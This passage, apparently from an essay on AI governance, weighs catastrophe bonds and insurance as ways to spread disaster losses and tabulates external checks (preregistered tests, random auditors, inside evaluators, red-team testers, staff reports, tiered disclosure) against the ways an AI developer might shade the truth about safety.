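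Catastrophe bonds could spread some of that loss. Investors who buy them receive interest but lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. But an insurer covers only what its customer would otherwise have to pay. A developer with $100 billion in assets can't pay for $1 trillion of damage, so it has little reason to insure the other $900 billion, and its premium wouldn't reflect most of the harm.

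### Matching the check to the claim

Each check works better against some ways of shading the truth than others. For example, registering tests in advance makes it hard for a company to drop a bad result, but doesn't stop it from wording a warning too mildly.

| Check | Shading it can catch | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests registered in advance | Dropped results; measures chosen after the scores came in | An outside body that receives every result | The developer runs the test secretly before registering it |
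| Auditors assigned at random and paid centrally | False claims to have met a standard | Clear standards, re-checks and enough qualified auditors | The standard is vague, or the same few auditors keep returning |
| Evaluators with inside access | Public wording that is milder than private estimates | Documents, interviews and the right to point out redactions | The company refuses requests or stops inviting them |
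| Testers who attack the safeguards | Overstated security and monitoring | Permission to attack systems in actual use | They find nothing, and people take that as proof of safety |
| Staff reports | Hidden incidents, delays, and what managers knew | Legal protection and a safe channel | Staff fear for their jobs and shares, or offer opinions without documents |
| Tiered disclosure | Redactions that hide embarrassment instead of trade secrets | A secure body that can overrule redactions | The body leaks, grows too close to the company or never gets the crucial file |
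| Insurance | Understated risk of accidents the developer would have to pay for | Liability for harm, past data and published premiums | The disaster is too rare to price or too large for anyone to cover |
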